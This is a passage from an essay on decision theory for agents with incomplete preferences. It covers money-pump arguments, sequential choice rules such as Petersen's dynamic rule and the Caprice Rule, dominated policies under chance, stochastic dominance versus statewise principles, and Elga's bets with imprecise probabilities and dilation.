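Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing money pump works against it, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. An agent that follows the inertia rule is unexploitable but not opportunistic, since it can keep A when A+ was available. Petersen's first six propositions concern agents with Suzumura consistent preferences.

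| Proposition | Procedure and rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, strong maximality | Certainty | The agent is unexploitable |
| 2 | Naive, dynamic rule | Certainty | A plan is acceptable later if and only if it was acceptable earlier |
| 3 | Naive, dynamic rule | Chance events that do not depend on later plans | The same as in 2 |
| 4 | Sophisticated with splitting, strong maximality | General | The agent may fail to be opportunistic |
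| 5 | Sophisticated with splitting, dynamic rule | Certainty | The agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | Sophisticated, dynamic rule | Chance events that may depend on later plans | Its present and later judgments of plans agree |

Proposition 1 holds because a pump that forces the agent along by strict preferences would need a cycle containing a strict preference, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. Gustafsson's Precaution pump is compatible with this result. Petersen counts a step as forced only if the agent's preferences leave it no alternative, but the agent in the Precaution pump takes A− because of a cautious rule about its future choices. Proposition 1 doesn't rule out a myopic agent drifting into a loss.

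Proposition 2 rules out that possibility for a naive agent that knows the tree. Even if the agent reconsiders its plan at every choice point, it will reach only outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start. Petersen calls the result unsurprising, and it follows almost entirely from condition (b), which tells the agent not to take up a plan that it would have rejected earlier. Still, the result counters John Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that incomplete preferences lead agents to pursue dominated strategies. Petersen replies that they assumed a particular way of choosing over time, and that other ways avoid the problem.

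Proposition 3 extends the result to trees with chance points. It assumes that the agent's preferences between plans are stable over time, and that the agent values a plan by weighting what follows each result of a chance event by that result's probability. It also assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward, which is normally true of a coin toss.

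A predictor can violate it. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees two transparent boxes. One always contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the agent, on seeing the million, to leave the $1,000 behind, so the chance of seeing the million depends on what the agent would do after seeing it. Proposition 3 doesn't cover such cases, but Proposition 6 does, because a sophisticated agent first works out what it will do later and then uses the probabilities that go with those choices. Petersen gives a sequential version of this problem by Bryan Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus as an example.

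The guarantee in Proposition 6 covers the plans that the agent will carry out. In the case with two transparent boxes, a sophisticated agent that cares only about money would take the $1,000 if it saw the million, so it cannot count on a plan to leave the $1,000. An updateless agent can follow that plan. Petersen's rule prevents incomplete preferences from adding to the sophisticated agent's losses, but it does not remove losses that a sophisticated agent with complete preferences would also suffer.

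### Why backward induction needs a memory

In 1995 Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a way to use backward induction when the agent's preferences permit more than one option at a later point. Petersen calls it the splitting procedure. The agent divides the problem into versions, each of which assumes that it will take a different permitted option at that point. It solves each version and then compares the solutions.

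The Single-Souring pump splits into two versions, depending on what the agent assumes it will take at the second point. If it assumes it will take A−, it keeps A, because giving up A leads to something worse. If it assumes it will take B, it may keep A or give it up. The solutions are therefore A and B, and no solution leads to A−. Splitting makes Gustafsson's caution unnecessary, because the agent may give up A on the assumption that it will take B.

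But the agent is not bound by that understanding. Rabinowicz's agents keep to a plan unless they have "a positive reason for deviation", and at the second point the agent has no positive reason to switch from B to A−. It has no reason against switching either, and maximality permits both, so A− becomes acceptable at the second point although it was unacceptable at the start. Petersen (2024) argues more generally, in the abstract of a talk, that maximal choice combined with backward induction does not guarantee dynamic consistency, even when incomplete preferences are acyclic.

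*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* traces the failure to the lack of a property called Set Expansion. A choice rule has this property if any two options permitted on a menu are either both permitted or both excluded when more options are added. Maximality lacks it when preferences are incomplete, because adding A to a menu of A− and B excludes A− but not B. Backward induction settles the later choice on the smaller menu, so it doesn't take into account that A− is worse than an option that was available earlier.

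When preferences are intransitive, splitting can go wrong even at the first choice. Suppose the teacher can give the prize to Carol now, or wait and then choose between Ann and Bob. She knows she would choose Ann over Bob, so her first choice is between Carol and Ann, whom she cannot rank, and she may choose Carol. If she considered all three students together, strong maximality would exclude Carol, because Carol ties with Bob and the teacher prefers Ann to Bob. Backward induction removes Bob before the teacher can use him to rule out Carol.

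Under the dynamic rule, the agent judges every plan against the whole tree. At the second point of the Single-Souring pump, condition (b) excludes A−, so the agent correctly predicts that it will take B. At the start of the prize problem, condition (a) excludes the plan to choose Carol. Backward induction can then proceed without restoring plans that were unacceptable at the start.

### Is this resoluteness under another name?

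The rules lead to these outcomes in the trees discussed so far. The status quo agent starts with A in every tree except the Dual-Souring pump, where it has no initial holding.

| Rule | Single-Souring | With sweetening | Dual-Souring | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | A | A | No verdict | A |
| Caprice | A or B | A+ or B | A or B | A or B |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | A+ or B | A or B | A or B |

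The rules also differ in how much the agent has to remember. A status quo agent needs to know only what it holds now. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule has to remember the options it has refused. It can forget any that are worse than another refused option, because by transitivity the better one rules out everything that the worse one does. An agent that follows Petersen's rule has to remember enough of the original tree to work out which plans were acceptable at the start. A resolute agent may have to remember less, since once it has picked a plan, it needs only the plan.

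The Caprice Rule and Petersen's rule are like resolute choice in that they violate separability. Under Petersen's rule, an agent that has given up A must take B at the second choice point, although it could take A− or B if the tree began there with the same options. Petersen calls the agents in Propositions 2 and 3 naive because they choose among plans afresh at every point, but a naive agent in the usual sense satisfies separability. Jaffray notes that any cooperation between an agent's successive selves violates separability, so solving each part of a tree on its own can at best be an auxiliary tool.

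However, they demand less of the agent. Unlike a resolute agent, an agent that follows Petersen's rule may change its mind, as long as it moves to another plan that was acceptable at the start. In the Precaution pump, it can refuse A− and A−− while planning to get A, then take B at the third point instead.

The rules also don't require willpower. Petersen describes a resolute agent as one that keeps to its plan even if it must later choose against its preferences. A reader of his post objected that this fits the philosopher David Gauthier's account of resoluteness, and that McClennen never spoke of choosing against one's preferences. If being resolute means being able to override a later preference, an agent can follow Petersen's rule without being resolute. The agent could not use the rule to stop taking the drug in Hammond's example, because condition (a) would forbid stopping once it preferred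 to continue.

If resoluteness instead means sensitivity to earlier parts of the tree, Petersen's rule is a weak form of it. An agent that reaches the second choice point without having made a plan has no commitment to honour, but if it knows that it could have kept A, it must still take B under the rule. This is because the plan leading to B was acceptable at the start and the plan leading to A− was not, which is also how an updateless agent would judge the two plans.

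## What changes when chance decides which choice the agent faces?

The Caprice Rule and Petersen's rule stop an agent from choosing something worse than an option it could have had earlier. But when chance decides which choice the agent faces, the agent can follow a dominated policy without ever having turned an option down.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a and b, and if tails, between c and d. The agent knows this beforehand, and it makes only one choice. The options have the following scores on two standards.

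| Coin | Option | First standard | Second standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | a | 4 | 0 |
| Heads | b | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | c | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | d | 0 | 4 |

The standards rank a and b differently, and they also rank c and d differently, so the agent has a preferential gap between the options in each pair. Whichever choice it faces, it may take either option.

A policy specifies one option for heads and one for tails. Its expected score on a standard is the average of its score if the coin lands heads and its score if the coin lands tails.

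| Policy | First standard | Second standard | Maximal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac (a on heads, c on tails) | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |
| ad | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| bd | 0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| bc | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

The policy bc is dominated, because ad scores higher on both standards. Yet the agent may take b when it faces the first pair and c when it faces the second.

Replacing b with a in bc raises the expected score on the first standard by 2 but lowers the score on the second by 0.5. Replacing c with d lowers the first score by 0.5 and raises the second by 2. The agent prefers neither change on its own, but making both raises each score by 1.5.

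To avoid bc, the agent must therefore let its choice on heads depend on what it would have done on tails. It must take a if it would have taken c, but it may take either a or b if it would have taken d. In the Single-Souring pump, the agent had to take account of A, an option it had given up, whereas here it has to take account of a choice it never faced.

### Choosing one branch at a time

The rules that solved the earlier trees do not obviously help. The agent starts with nothing, so it has no status quo to keep. It also hasn't turned down any option, so Thornley's backward-looking policy does not rule out choosing b on heads or c on tails.

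Petersen's rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* compares whole policies, so it excludes bc before the toss. But b also belongs to bd, and c to ac, both of which are acceptable. Suppose the agent picks a policy afresh after the toss. On heads it might pick bd and take b, and on tails it might pick ac and take c. Its earlier self would have accepted either policy, but the agent's dispositions together amount to bc.

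An agent that tosses its own fair coin to choose within each pair also does badly. Its expected score is 1.25 on each standard, compared with 2 for ad. Any agent with some chance of taking b on heads and some chance of taking c on tails has a dominated policy. So the usual advice to pick arbitrarily when no option is better is safe for a single choice, but it can lead to a dominated policy when a coin decides which choice the agent faces.

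A resolute agent avoids the problem by sticking to the maximal policy it picked before the toss, and an updateless agent can avoid it with a fixed tie-breaking rule. In this tree, an agent that doesn't know what it would have done had the coin landed the other way can also avoid it by taking a on heads and d on tails, since neither choice is part of bc.

None of this is necessary for an agent that maximizes the expected value of a single utility function u. It values a policy at half of u for the heads option plus half of u for the tails option. Each half depends on only one choice, so the agent gets the highest total by taking a best option after heads and a best option after tails. If it is indifferent between the two options in a pair, either gives the same total.

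### The swap argument

Choices that are each acceptable can combine into a dominated policy. But if nobody predicts the agent and its policy is maximal at the start, the agent will not prefer another continuation at any point it reaches with positive probability. The proof swaps one part of a policy for another.

Let π be a policy that is maximal at the start, and let n be a choice point that the agent reaches with probability p > 0 if it follows π. Suppose that at n the agent prefers some continuation σ to the rest of π. Let π′ be the policy that consists of σ from n onwards and is otherwise the same as π.

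For each standard i, let v_i(π) and v_i(σ) be the expected scores of the two continuations from n onwards, and let r_i be the expected score if the agent never reaches n. At the start, the two policies have the expected scores

- for π: p × v_i(π) + (1 − p) × r_i
- for π′: p × v_i(σ) + (1 − p) × r_i

The difference is p × (v_i(σ) − v_i(π)). Because the agent prefers σ at n, it is at least 0 on every standard and above 0 on at least one. So the agent would have preferred π′ to π at the start, which contradicts the assumption that π was maximal.

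A resolute agent in such a tree may have to choose between options it cannot rank, but it never has to override a preference. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same, so it doesn't apply to the potential addict. It also assumes that p and r_i are the same for both policies, but a predictor can make either one depend on the policy.

In the counterfactual mugging, refusing to pay changes r_i, because it lowers the payoff on heads. In the case with two transparent boxes, taking the $1,000 changes p, the chance of seeing the million. In both cases, the best policy can require the agent to do something it disprefers at the time.

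The condition that p is positive also matters. In *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, Huntley and Troffaes (2012) give an example in which an agent would choose between expected utilities of 1.2 and 1 after an event with probability zero. The choice doesn't affect the value of the whole policy, so a policy that includes the worse option still counts as optimal.

### When whole plans and single steps agree

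How far these results extend depends on the agent's choice rule. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) compares two ways of finding what an agent may do after some point in a tree. One is to find the optimal policies for the whole tree and look at what they prescribe from that point on. The other is to treat the rest of the tree as a separate problem. A rule is *subtree perfect* if the two always agree at points that some optimal policy reaches.

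They prove that a rule for choosing among gambles has this property in every tree only if it amounts to maximizing a complete and transitive ranking. The rule must also satisfy a form of independence and a technical condition about gambles that differ only in ways already ruled out. Maximality therefore doesn't have the property in every tree when preferences are incomplete. It typically fails when one choice follows another, as with A− in the Single-Souring pump.

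Maximality can pass the test when a chance event comes before a single choice, as in the tree with a, b, c and d. The maximal policies there are ac, ad and bd. Together they allow a and b on heads and c and d on tails, which is exactly what the agent may choose if it considers each side separately. The test therefore detects no conflict, even though the policy bc is dominated.

Huntley and Troffaes describe a similar tree, with a 50–50 chance event and two options after each outcome. All four options are acceptable locally, but only two of the four policies are optimal. They use the tree to show that subtree perfectness is weaker than full agreement between choosing a plan and choosing step by step. A list of permitted options for each choice point cannot express the restriction, because any list that allows both options on heads and both on tails also allows bc.

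The two authors also study a weaker property, which requires only that every optimal policy continue in a way that is optimal from each point it reaches. This is the general form of the swap argument. Besides a version of the technical condition, it requires two things:

- An option that is unacceptable on a menu stays unacceptable when the menu grows.
- If a continuation is unacceptable after some event, a plan that includes it is also unacceptable when the alternatives differ only in what they prescribe after that event.

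Maximality meets these conditions when every possible event has positive probability. Huntley and Troffaes assume throughout that the agent's decisions don't affect the probabilities of events, so their results don't cover problems with predictors.

If removing unacceptable options from a menu also never changes which of the others are acceptable, backward induction finds exactly the same policies as comparing all policies at once. In *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) prove that maximality meets this condition too. They work with agents that have a set of probability distributions and a single utility function, but the conditions also hold when the probabilities are known and the gaps in preference come from several scores.

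Unlike ordinary backward induction, their method keeps every maximal partial plan instead of selecting one. It then combines these partial plans and removes the dominated combinations. In the coin example, it removes nothing on heads or tails, and removes bc only when it returns to the toss and compares the four combinations. An earlier version by Daniel Kikuti and colleagues compares plans only at choice points. No choice comes before the toss, so that version would keep bc.

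This shortcut matters in large trees, because a tree with n two-way choices on every path has at least 2ⁿ policies. But it doesn't work for every cautious rule. Under Γ-maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case expected value, backward induction can select a plan that is worse than another available plan.

The method calculates which policies are maximal, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will carry one out. Huntley and Troffaes acknowledge that an agent keeps to its policy "only by his own resolution", and suggest that the approach may suit someone who instructs others in advance. For an agent with preference gaps, resolution here means that its choices after heads and after tails fit the same policy.

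### No single weighting supports bc

We can also see what is wrong with bc by combining the two scores, with a weight of w on the first and 1 − w on the second, where w is between 0 and 1.

On heads, a is worth 4w and b is worth 1 − w, so b is at least as good as a only if w is at most 0.2. On tails, c is worth w and d is worth 4(1 − w), so c is at least as good as d only if w is at least 0.8. No weight satisfies both. An agent that takes b treats one point on the second standard as worth at least four on the first, but an agent that takes c does the reverse.

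| Weight on the first score | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | bd |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | ad |
| Above 0.8 | ac |

At exactly 0.2, bd and ad tie, and at exactly 0.8, ad and ac tie.

Each of the three maximal policies is best under some weight. This holds in general if the agent can also use *randomized policies*, which pick among policies with chosen probabilities. Without them, an undominated policy may not be best under any weight. Suppose three policies score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). Neither of the first two dominates the third. But with weight w on the first score, they get 4w and 4(1 − w), the larger of which is always at least 2, while the third always gets 1.5. If the agent can toss a fair coin between the first two, its expected scores are (2, 2), which dominates (1.5, 1.5).

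The general proof represents each policy, including the randomized ones, as a point whose coordinates are its expected scores on the two standards. Randomizing between two policies can give any point on the line segment between them, so the available points form a convex set, one without dents or holes. Let s be the point of an undominated policy. The points that beat s on both standards are those above and to the right of it, and none of them is available.

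These two convex sets do not overlap, so a straight line separates them. The line determines a pair of weights, not both zero, under which no available point has a higher weighted sum than any point that beats s. Neither weight can be negative, because the points that beat s extend upwards and to the right without limit. Some points that beat s are arbitrarily close to it, so no available point has a higher weighted sum than s. Dividing both weights by their total gives w and 1 − w.

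If there are finitely many policies to randomize between, one can choose positive values for both weights. Conversely, any policy that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights is undominated, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. An observer could therefore describe any undominated policy as the choice of an agent with complete preferences, although the agent need not accept the weights.

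### Opaque sweetening

So far, the case against bc has relied on expected scores. Someone could object that ad never gives the agent anything it prefers to what bc would have given it. On heads, ad gives a and bc gives b. On tails, ad gives d and bc gives c. In each case, the agent has a preferential gap between the two outcomes.

Whether bc is worse therefore depends on how the agent should rank gambles when it cannot rank all their outcomes. Caspar Hare's puzzle of *opaque sweetening*, from *Take the sugar* (2010), has the same structure. The agent has a gap between A and B that remains when either is slightly improved. Bales, Cohen and Handfield quote Hare's example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. A fair coin decides which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B. The agent does not see the result, but it sees that the right-hand box also contains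 a dollar.

| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A+ | B+ |
| Take the left box | B | A |

Must the agent take the right box? The dollar seems to be a reason to take it, and nothing the agent knows favours the left one. But the agent also knows that it would not prefer the right box if it could look inside.

The choice between ad and bc has the same form. Since d improves on b and a improves on c, the policy ad offers better versions of bc's two outcomes with the same chances, but on opposite sides of the coin.

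Hare leans towards a theory he calls *prospectism*, which permits an act if and only if it has the highest expected utility under some coherent completion of the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so all of them favour the right box. Likewise, none of the weights in the coin example favours bc over ad.

### The case for stochastic dominance

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the same verdict without choosing a full theory of how to rank gambles. Their principle, Stochastic Dominance, requires an agent to prefer gamble G to gamble H if two conditions hold:

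- For every possible outcome X, G is at least as likely as H to give something at least as good as X.
- For some possible outcome, G is more likely than H to do so.

By this principle, the agent must prefer ad to bc. Both policies give it a half chance of something at least as good as b and a half chance of something at least as good as c. But ad also gives it a half chance of a, and bc offers nothing as good as a. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also argues for using the principle when some outcomes are not comparable.

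The opposing principle, which Francis and Gustafsson call Statewise Maximality, is that if an agent can rationally have no preference for G's outcome over H's in any state, it can rationally have no preference for G over H. One argument for this is that an agent may defer to its better-informed self, which would have no preference for the right box.

They reply that an agent should not always adopt an attitude that it knows its better-informed self would have. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though it knows it will prefer one of them once it learns how the coin landed. Defenders of deference therefore have to explain why the agent should defer about a lack of preference in particular.

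Their positive argument applies to the coin example. Let n be an outcome with score (0, 0), which is worse than both b and c. Consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | b | c | n |
| G2 | n | c | b |
| G3 | c | n | b |
| G4 | c | b | n |

Swapping two outcomes between equally likely states turns each gamble into the next. Every swap exchanges n with either b or c, and the agent can compare n with both. Francis and Gustafsson hold that the agent should be indifferent to such swaps, because it would otherwise have to reject reasoning about chances almost entirely. By transitivity, it is then indifferent between G1 and G4.

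G1 and G4 give the same outcome in state 3. The Sure-Thing Principle allows the agent to ignore any state in which two gambles agree, so it is indifferent between getting b in state 1 and c in state 2, and getting c in state 1 and b in state 2. By the same reasoning, it is indifferent between bc and a gamble that gives c on heads and b on tails. But ad gives a better outcome than that gamble on heads, where a is better than c, and on tails, where d is better than b. The agent must therefore prefer ad to bc.

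The Sure-Thing Principle is the premise most open to dispute, since agents with Allais's pattern of preferences violate it. Francis and Gustafsson cite a money pump against such agents, but an agent that gives up separability can escape it. But preferential gaps alone are no reason to reject the principle. An agent that ranks policies by expected scores satisfies the principle, since it compares ac with bc the same way it compares a with b.

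### The case for judging state by state

Bales and colleagues defend Competitiveness, a principle close to Statewise Maximality. Under it, an act is permissible if, in every state, its consequence is no worse than that of any alternative. This permits both the left box and bc. They think it implausible that an agent must treat the choice between two boxes like a choice between one closed box and the same box with a dollar added. In the second choice, the agent prefers to have the extra dollar whatever the box contains.

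They also reject the argument that you should take the right box because the dollar is a reason to take it and nothing favours the left. In their counterexample, A is a voucher for a suit shop, B is a voucher for a casual clothes shop, S is a suit and D is a dollar.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | A + S + D | B + D |
| Left box | B + S | A |

The agent strongly prefers B + S to anything that includes A, because B + S gives it both casual clothes and a suit. The boxes offer equal chances of A, B and S, and only the right box has the dollar, but the agent should clearly take the left one.

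This is a good objection to counting the parts of outcomes as separate reasons, but not to Stochastic Dominance, which compares whole outcomes. Only the left box offers a chance of something as good as B + S, so the principle does not favour the right box. The scores of a, b, c and d also describe whole outcomes, so no hidden interaction between their parts can justify bc.

They also object that prospectism is too sensitive to the probabilities. Suppose the right box contains A only if a die lands on six, and B otherwise. Prospectism now permits the agent to take either box, even though the dollar is still in the right one. But the left box has a five-in-six chance of containing A, compared with one in six for the right box, and that difference could easily matter more than a dollar to someone who gives A a lot of weight.

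In the coin example, the improvements are large, so the verdict depends less on the exact probability of heads. If the coin lands heads with probability p, ad scores (4p, 4 − 4p) and bc scores (1 − p, p), so ad dominates bc whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If a and d had scored only 1.01 instead of 4 on their better standard, ad would dominate only for p between about 0.498 and 0.502.

Stochastic Dominance alone counts against bc only when the coin is exactly fair. For other coins, the case against bc needs the stronger assumption that the agent ranks gambles by expected scores. Francis and Gustafsson give an example that makes this assumption plausible. A job offers a choice between a fixed package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both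 money and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the fixed package, even if they could not rank it against either package in the gamble.

Strengthening the state-by-state approach also causes problems. Bales and colleagues are attracted to a further principle, Strong Competitiveness, which requires an agent to choose a competitive act if some acts are competitive and others are not. Francis and Gustafsson's example against a similar principle is also a problem for this one. Suppose three gambles give the following outcomes in three equally likely states, and the agent has a preferential gap between B and A and between B and A+.

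| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

In a choice between the first two gambles, only the first is competitive, because the second is worse in state 1 and never better. For the same reason, the agent must choose the second over the third, and the third over the first. These required choices form a cycle, even though all three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes. Competitiveness avoids this cycle because it only permits acts and never requires them. Some conflict may be unavoidable, since *Hard Choices Made Harder* gives an impossibility result that no decision theory for such preferences satisfies a few independently plausible constraints.

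Repetition makes Competitiveness harder to accept as a guide to policies. Suppose the agent faces the coin problem 100 times and its scores are added together. If the coin lands heads 50 times, bc gives a total of (50, 50) and ad gives (200, 200). The total from ad is better on both standards if there are between 21 and 79 heads, which is almost certain. Competitiveness permits b or c each time if the agent considers each toss separately, but it does not support repeating bc if the agent considers the whole series.

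## What if the preferences are incomplete because the beliefs are imprecise?

An agent that cares about only one thing can still have incomplete preferences if it can't say how likely some event is. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think this evidence doesn't support an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, only a range, such as 10% to 80%.

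A set P of probability functions can represent imprecise beliefs. Each function p in P gives every option an expected value, so the functions play the role of the two standards in earlier examples. The agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X's expected value is at least as high as Y's under every p in P. It has a preferential gap between X and Y when X has the higher expected value under some functions in P and Y has the higher expected value under others.

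Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste, and its expected value runs from $10 to $80. The agent prefers the ticket to $5 and prefers $90 to the ticket, but it has a gap between the ticket and $45. The gap remains if someone adds a dollar to either option.

### Three rules

Besides maximality, there are two other rules for choosing with a set of probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, use one menu to show that all three rules differ. There are two possible states, and the probability of the second can be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

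| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Range of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| g | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

- **Maximality** permits all three, because no option beats another under every probability function.
- **E-admissibility**, a rule proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if it is best under at least one function. It permits f and g but not h, because under every function the better of f and g is worth at least 0.5.
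- **Maximin** picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, so it permits only h.

Maximality permits h only because the menu doesn't include a coin toss between f and g, which would be worth 0.5 under every function. The weighted-sum result for policies in the previous section needed randomization for the same reason.

Maximin gives each option a single number, so its ranking is complete, but it violates independence. A maximin agent is indifferent between f and g, since both have a lowest value of 0.25. Independence implies that a coin toss between f and g should be as good as g, but the agent values the toss at 0.5.

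### Elga's two bets

Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose that the agent's probability for H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent cares only about money. Someone offers it a bet against H, which loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Immediately afterwards, they offer it a bet on H, which wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows in advance about both offers and that its opinion about H will not change between them.

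| Plan | Expected value when H has probability p | Range | Maximal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Accept only the bet against H | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 | Yes |
| Accept only the bet on H | 25p − 10 | −7.5 to 10 | Yes |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | No |

An agent that refuses both bets forgoes a sure $5. An agent with a single probability p for H would never refuse both, because it would refuse the bet against H only if p were at least 0.6 and the bet on H only if p were at most 0.4. But the agent whose probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8 has a preferential gap between taking and refusing each bet, so maximality permits each refusal.

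A naive agent may refuse the bet against H because it plans to accept only the bet on H. When the bet on H arrives, the agent makes a new plan and may refuse that bet too.

Looking ahead does not reliably help. Suppose a sophisticated agent expects to refuse the bet on H whatever it does now. It is then choosing between the bet against H alone and nothing, and it has a gap between them. It may refuse the bet against H, and if its prediction is correct, it ends up with nothing. In the Single-Souring pump, by contrast, no such prediction led to the dominated outcome.

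Gustafsson's precautionary rule does prevent this loss. It requires the agent to accept the bet against H, because refusing could lead to $0, which is worse than the $5 that accepting could lead to, and no possible result of accepting is worse than any possible result of refusing. If the bet on H came first, the rule would require the agent to accept that one instead, for the same reason, so the bet the agent must accept depends on the order of the offers.

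A resolute agent that plans to accept only the bet on H refuses the bet against H and then accepts the bet on H, and neither step goes against its preferences. Petersen's rule also prevents the loss. After the agent has refused the bet against H, the rule requires it to accept the bet on H, because accepting only that bet was acceptable at the start and refusing both was not.

### Replies to Elga

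Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has sharp probabilities, but Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld accept that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Levi thought that an agent need not choose by the same probability function on different occasions, and that requiring this would make our judgments too rigid over time. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

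One could instead require the agent to bet as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of its range. It would then accept both bets, but it would also have to value the $100 ticket at exactly $45. Such an exact price seems unjustified if the evidence is too thin to determine a single probability.

Another proposal is that acting narrows the agent's beliefs. Refusing the bet against H would lead the agent to give H a probability between 60% and 80%, and so to want the bet on H. Elga objects that, on this proposal, putting on a rain poncho would make someone confident of rain without their having learned anything about the weather.

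Two further replies do not involve a change in the agent's beliefs. On the first, an agent that refuses the bet against H should plan to accept the bet on H, and then do so. On the second, a *sequence* of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational. Elga adapts the second reply from comments by Caspar Hare and from a principle of Brian Weatherson's called "Caprice". Thornley later gave his own rule the same name.

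Elga answers both with an agent called Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused the bet against H and is now offered the bet on H. In the other, the bet on H is the only one she is ever offered. Accepting this bet has the same consequences in both situations, and so does refusing it. Elga infers that the same choices must be rational for her in both. He thinks that if Sally doesn't mind breaking plans, a rule against breaking them is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

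This is an argument for separability, and Elga's assumptions rule out one way to resist it. Machina's mother could say that her son's lost chance still mattered to her, but Sally cares only about money. Still, the case against refusing both bets relies on a comparison with $5 that Sally can no longer get when she considers the bet on H. Thoma's complaint that money-pump arguments mix two standards therefore applies here too. Elga's argument gives someone who already accepts separability a reason to reject imprecise beliefs, but someone who judges whole plans can keep them.

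Maximin also escapes the argument, as Elga later conceded. A maximin agent that evaluated each bet in isolation would refuse both, since their lowest expected values are −5 and −7.5. But an agent that looks ahead sees that if it accepts the bet against H, it will then accept the bet on H to secure $5, and that if it refuses the first bet, it will refuse the second as well. Its first choice is therefore between $5 and $0, so it accepts both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga credits Seidenfeld and, independently, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with pointing this out. He adds that maximin has a different drawback, since it can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

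### When learning widens a belief

Evidence sometimes widens a range of probabilities instead of narrowing it, an effect called dilation. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate it with two urns, X and Y, each holding ten marbles. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it.

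If urn X holds k black marbles, urn Y holds 10 − k. The probability of drawing black is then

½ × k/10 + ½ × (10 − k)/10 = ½

whatever k is. The agent's probability for black is therefore exactly 0.5. If it learns that the coin selected X, its probability becomes k/10, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if it learns that the coin selected Y. The agent knows beforehand that learning the urn will widen its belief, whichever urn it turns out to be.

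Now suppose the agent is offered a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the agent learns the urn, the bet is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 under every probability function. Afterwards it is worth anything from −1 to 3, depending on the probability function. A maximin agent would accept the bet before learning the urn and decline it afterwards.

Suppose this agent can either learn the urn for free and then decide whether to bet, or pay 0.1 to decide without learning. A naive maximin agent chooses to learn, because learning the urn and then betting whatever it learns is worth 1, the highest guaranteed value available. Once it knows the urn, it abandons this plan, declines the bet and gets 0. A sophisticated maximin agent foresees that it would get 0 if it learned, so it pays to avoid learning and takes the bet, which is worth 0.9 after the payment.

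This conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that free evidence never has negative expected value for an agent with sharp probabilities. An agent who has the evidence can choose the best act for each finding, and on average this does at least as well as choosing a single act for all of them. For example, if urn X were known to be all black and Y all white, the agent would bet only after learning that the urn was X. The opportunity to bet would then be worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, compared with 1 for betting without the evidence.

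### Sophisticated choice by committee

Bradley and Steele ask whether an agent that follows maximality would also pay to avoid the information. They picture its probability functions as members of a committee. Mrs. Black is certain that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White is certain that they are all in Y. By Good's theorem, each would choose to learn if making the later choice alone. So one might think the committee should unanimously choose to learn.

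But neither member controls the later choice. Once the committee knows the urn, Mrs. Black and Mr. White disagree about whether to bet, and maximality permits both answers. On Bradley and Steele's account of sophisticated choice, each member must therefore allow for everything that the committee might do. Mrs. Black thinks that betting is worth 3 if the urn is X and −1 if it is Y, and that declining is worth 0. Depending on what the committee does in each case, learning is worth one of four amounts to her:

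- 1.5 if it bets only on X
- 1 if it bets on either urn
- 0 if it never bets
- −0.5 if it bets only on Y

Bradley and Steele rule out an option only if, for every member, the option's highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of some alternative. Paying to avoid the information is worth 0.9, while learning it has a lowest possible value of −0.5 and a highest of 1.5, so the rule permits both.

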